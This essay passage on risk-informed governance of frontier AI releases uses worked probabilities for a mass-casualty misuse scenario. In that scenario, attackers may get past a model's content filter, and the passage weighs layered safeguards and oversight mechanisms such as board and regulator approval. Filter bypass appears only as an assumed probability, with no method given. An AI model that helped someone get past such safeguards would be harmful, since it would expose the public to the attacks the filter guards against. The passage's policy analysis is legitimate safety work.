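Suppose a developer's tolerance is a 0.1% chance per year that someone uses its model to kill 1,000 people or more. The model has one safeguard, a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The developer's analysts estimate a 2% chance that a capable group will attempt such an attack in a given year, a 10% chance that the group will get past the filter, and a 30% chance that the attack will then succeed:

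0.02 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.06%

If one expert puts the chance of an attempt at 2%, a risk-based rule allows the developer to release the model. But if another expert puts it at 4%, the risk is 0.12% and the developer must hold the model back. The decision depends on whether 2% or 4% is right, which nobody can show.

Under a risk-informed approach, reviewers would also ask what happens if the filter fails. If someone published a trick that gets past it every time, the risk would rise to 0.6% on the first estimate and 1.2% on the second, or 6 to 12 times the tolerance. Reviewers would probably ask for a second safeguard, such as checking the identity and purpose of customers who want help with advanced biology.

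| | If 2% attempt an attack | If 4% attempt an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| Filter only, after it fails | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Filter and customer checks | 0.006% | 0.012% |
| Both, after the filter fails | 0.06% | 0.12% |

The last two rows assume that the checks stop nine attackers in ten, whether or not the filter works. With both safeguards in place, the risk is well within the tolerance on either expert's estimate. Even if the filter fails, the risk is close to the tolerance. The reviewers would therefore make the same decision whichever expert was right. They might also require the developer to measure how often testers get past the filter, and to restrict access if the rate rises above 10%.

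The estimate was still useful because it showed how much depended on the filter and how much the customer checks would help. But reviewers who work for the developer could use the same freedom to approve the model with only the filter, perhaps because a rival was about to release a similar model.

### If the number never binds

The main objection to risk-informed decisions is that a developer with, say, a tolerance of 0.1% and an estimated risk of 0.3% could release its model anyway and say it had taken the number into account. Nobody could prove otherwise, and the company would have broken no promise. It might even look more responsible than a company that behaved the same way but had no tolerance.

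One answer is to make the consequences of crossing the number binding without fixing the final decision. Koessler and colleagues suggest several:

- **Further testing.** The developer has to run a more thorough set of tests, possibly with outside evaluators. This was the most popular response in the survey. It could expose a bad estimate, but wouldn't stop a company from ignoring the results unless the evaluators could publish them.
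- **The board's approval.** The company's directors have to be told, and could have to give permission. This makes it harder for executives to claim that they didn't know, but directors usually have a financial interest in the release too.
- **A regulator's approval.** A public body could veto the release or have to give permission first. This is the strongest of these checks, and the regulator needs enough expertise to question the developer's analysis.

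A developer could also be required to explain publicly why it went ahead. Companies listed in London already follow a "comply or explain" corporate governance code, which lets them depart from its rules if they give their reasons. The UK's financial reporting regulator has complained that many explanations are poor. An AI developer would need to publish its estimate, its reasons for going ahead and the safeguards it considered, or its explanation could be just as poor.

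Any of these consequences gives a developer some reason to keep its estimate below the line, but usually a weaker one than a ban would. Suppose a model would earn $2.4 billion over a year. If crossing the line cancels the release, all of that revenue depends on the estimate. If crossing it triggers a month's review, the developer would lose about $200 million. A regulator can weaken the incentive further by copying the NRC and increasing its scrutiny gradually as the estimate rises. A developer gains little from lowering an estimate from 0.11% to 0.09% if both figures lead to nearly the same review.

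A second, higher number could be a strict limit. For example, a risk above 0.1% might require a regulator's permission, while nobody could approve a risk above 1%. If a developer underestimated a true risk of 2% by a factor of ten, its estimate of 0.2% would be too low to trigger the ban but high enough to trigger the review, where someone else could find the mistake. If the developer underestimated the risk by more than a factor of twenty, its estimate would trigger neither.

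The NRC's rule for changes that operators approve themselves offers a simple template. If a model's estimated risk were below a set threshold, the developer could release it on its own authority. Above the threshold, the developer would need permission from a regulator, which could consider the benefits, the safeguards and the quality of the estimate before deciding. No US agency yet has the power to grant or refuse that permission for frontier AI.
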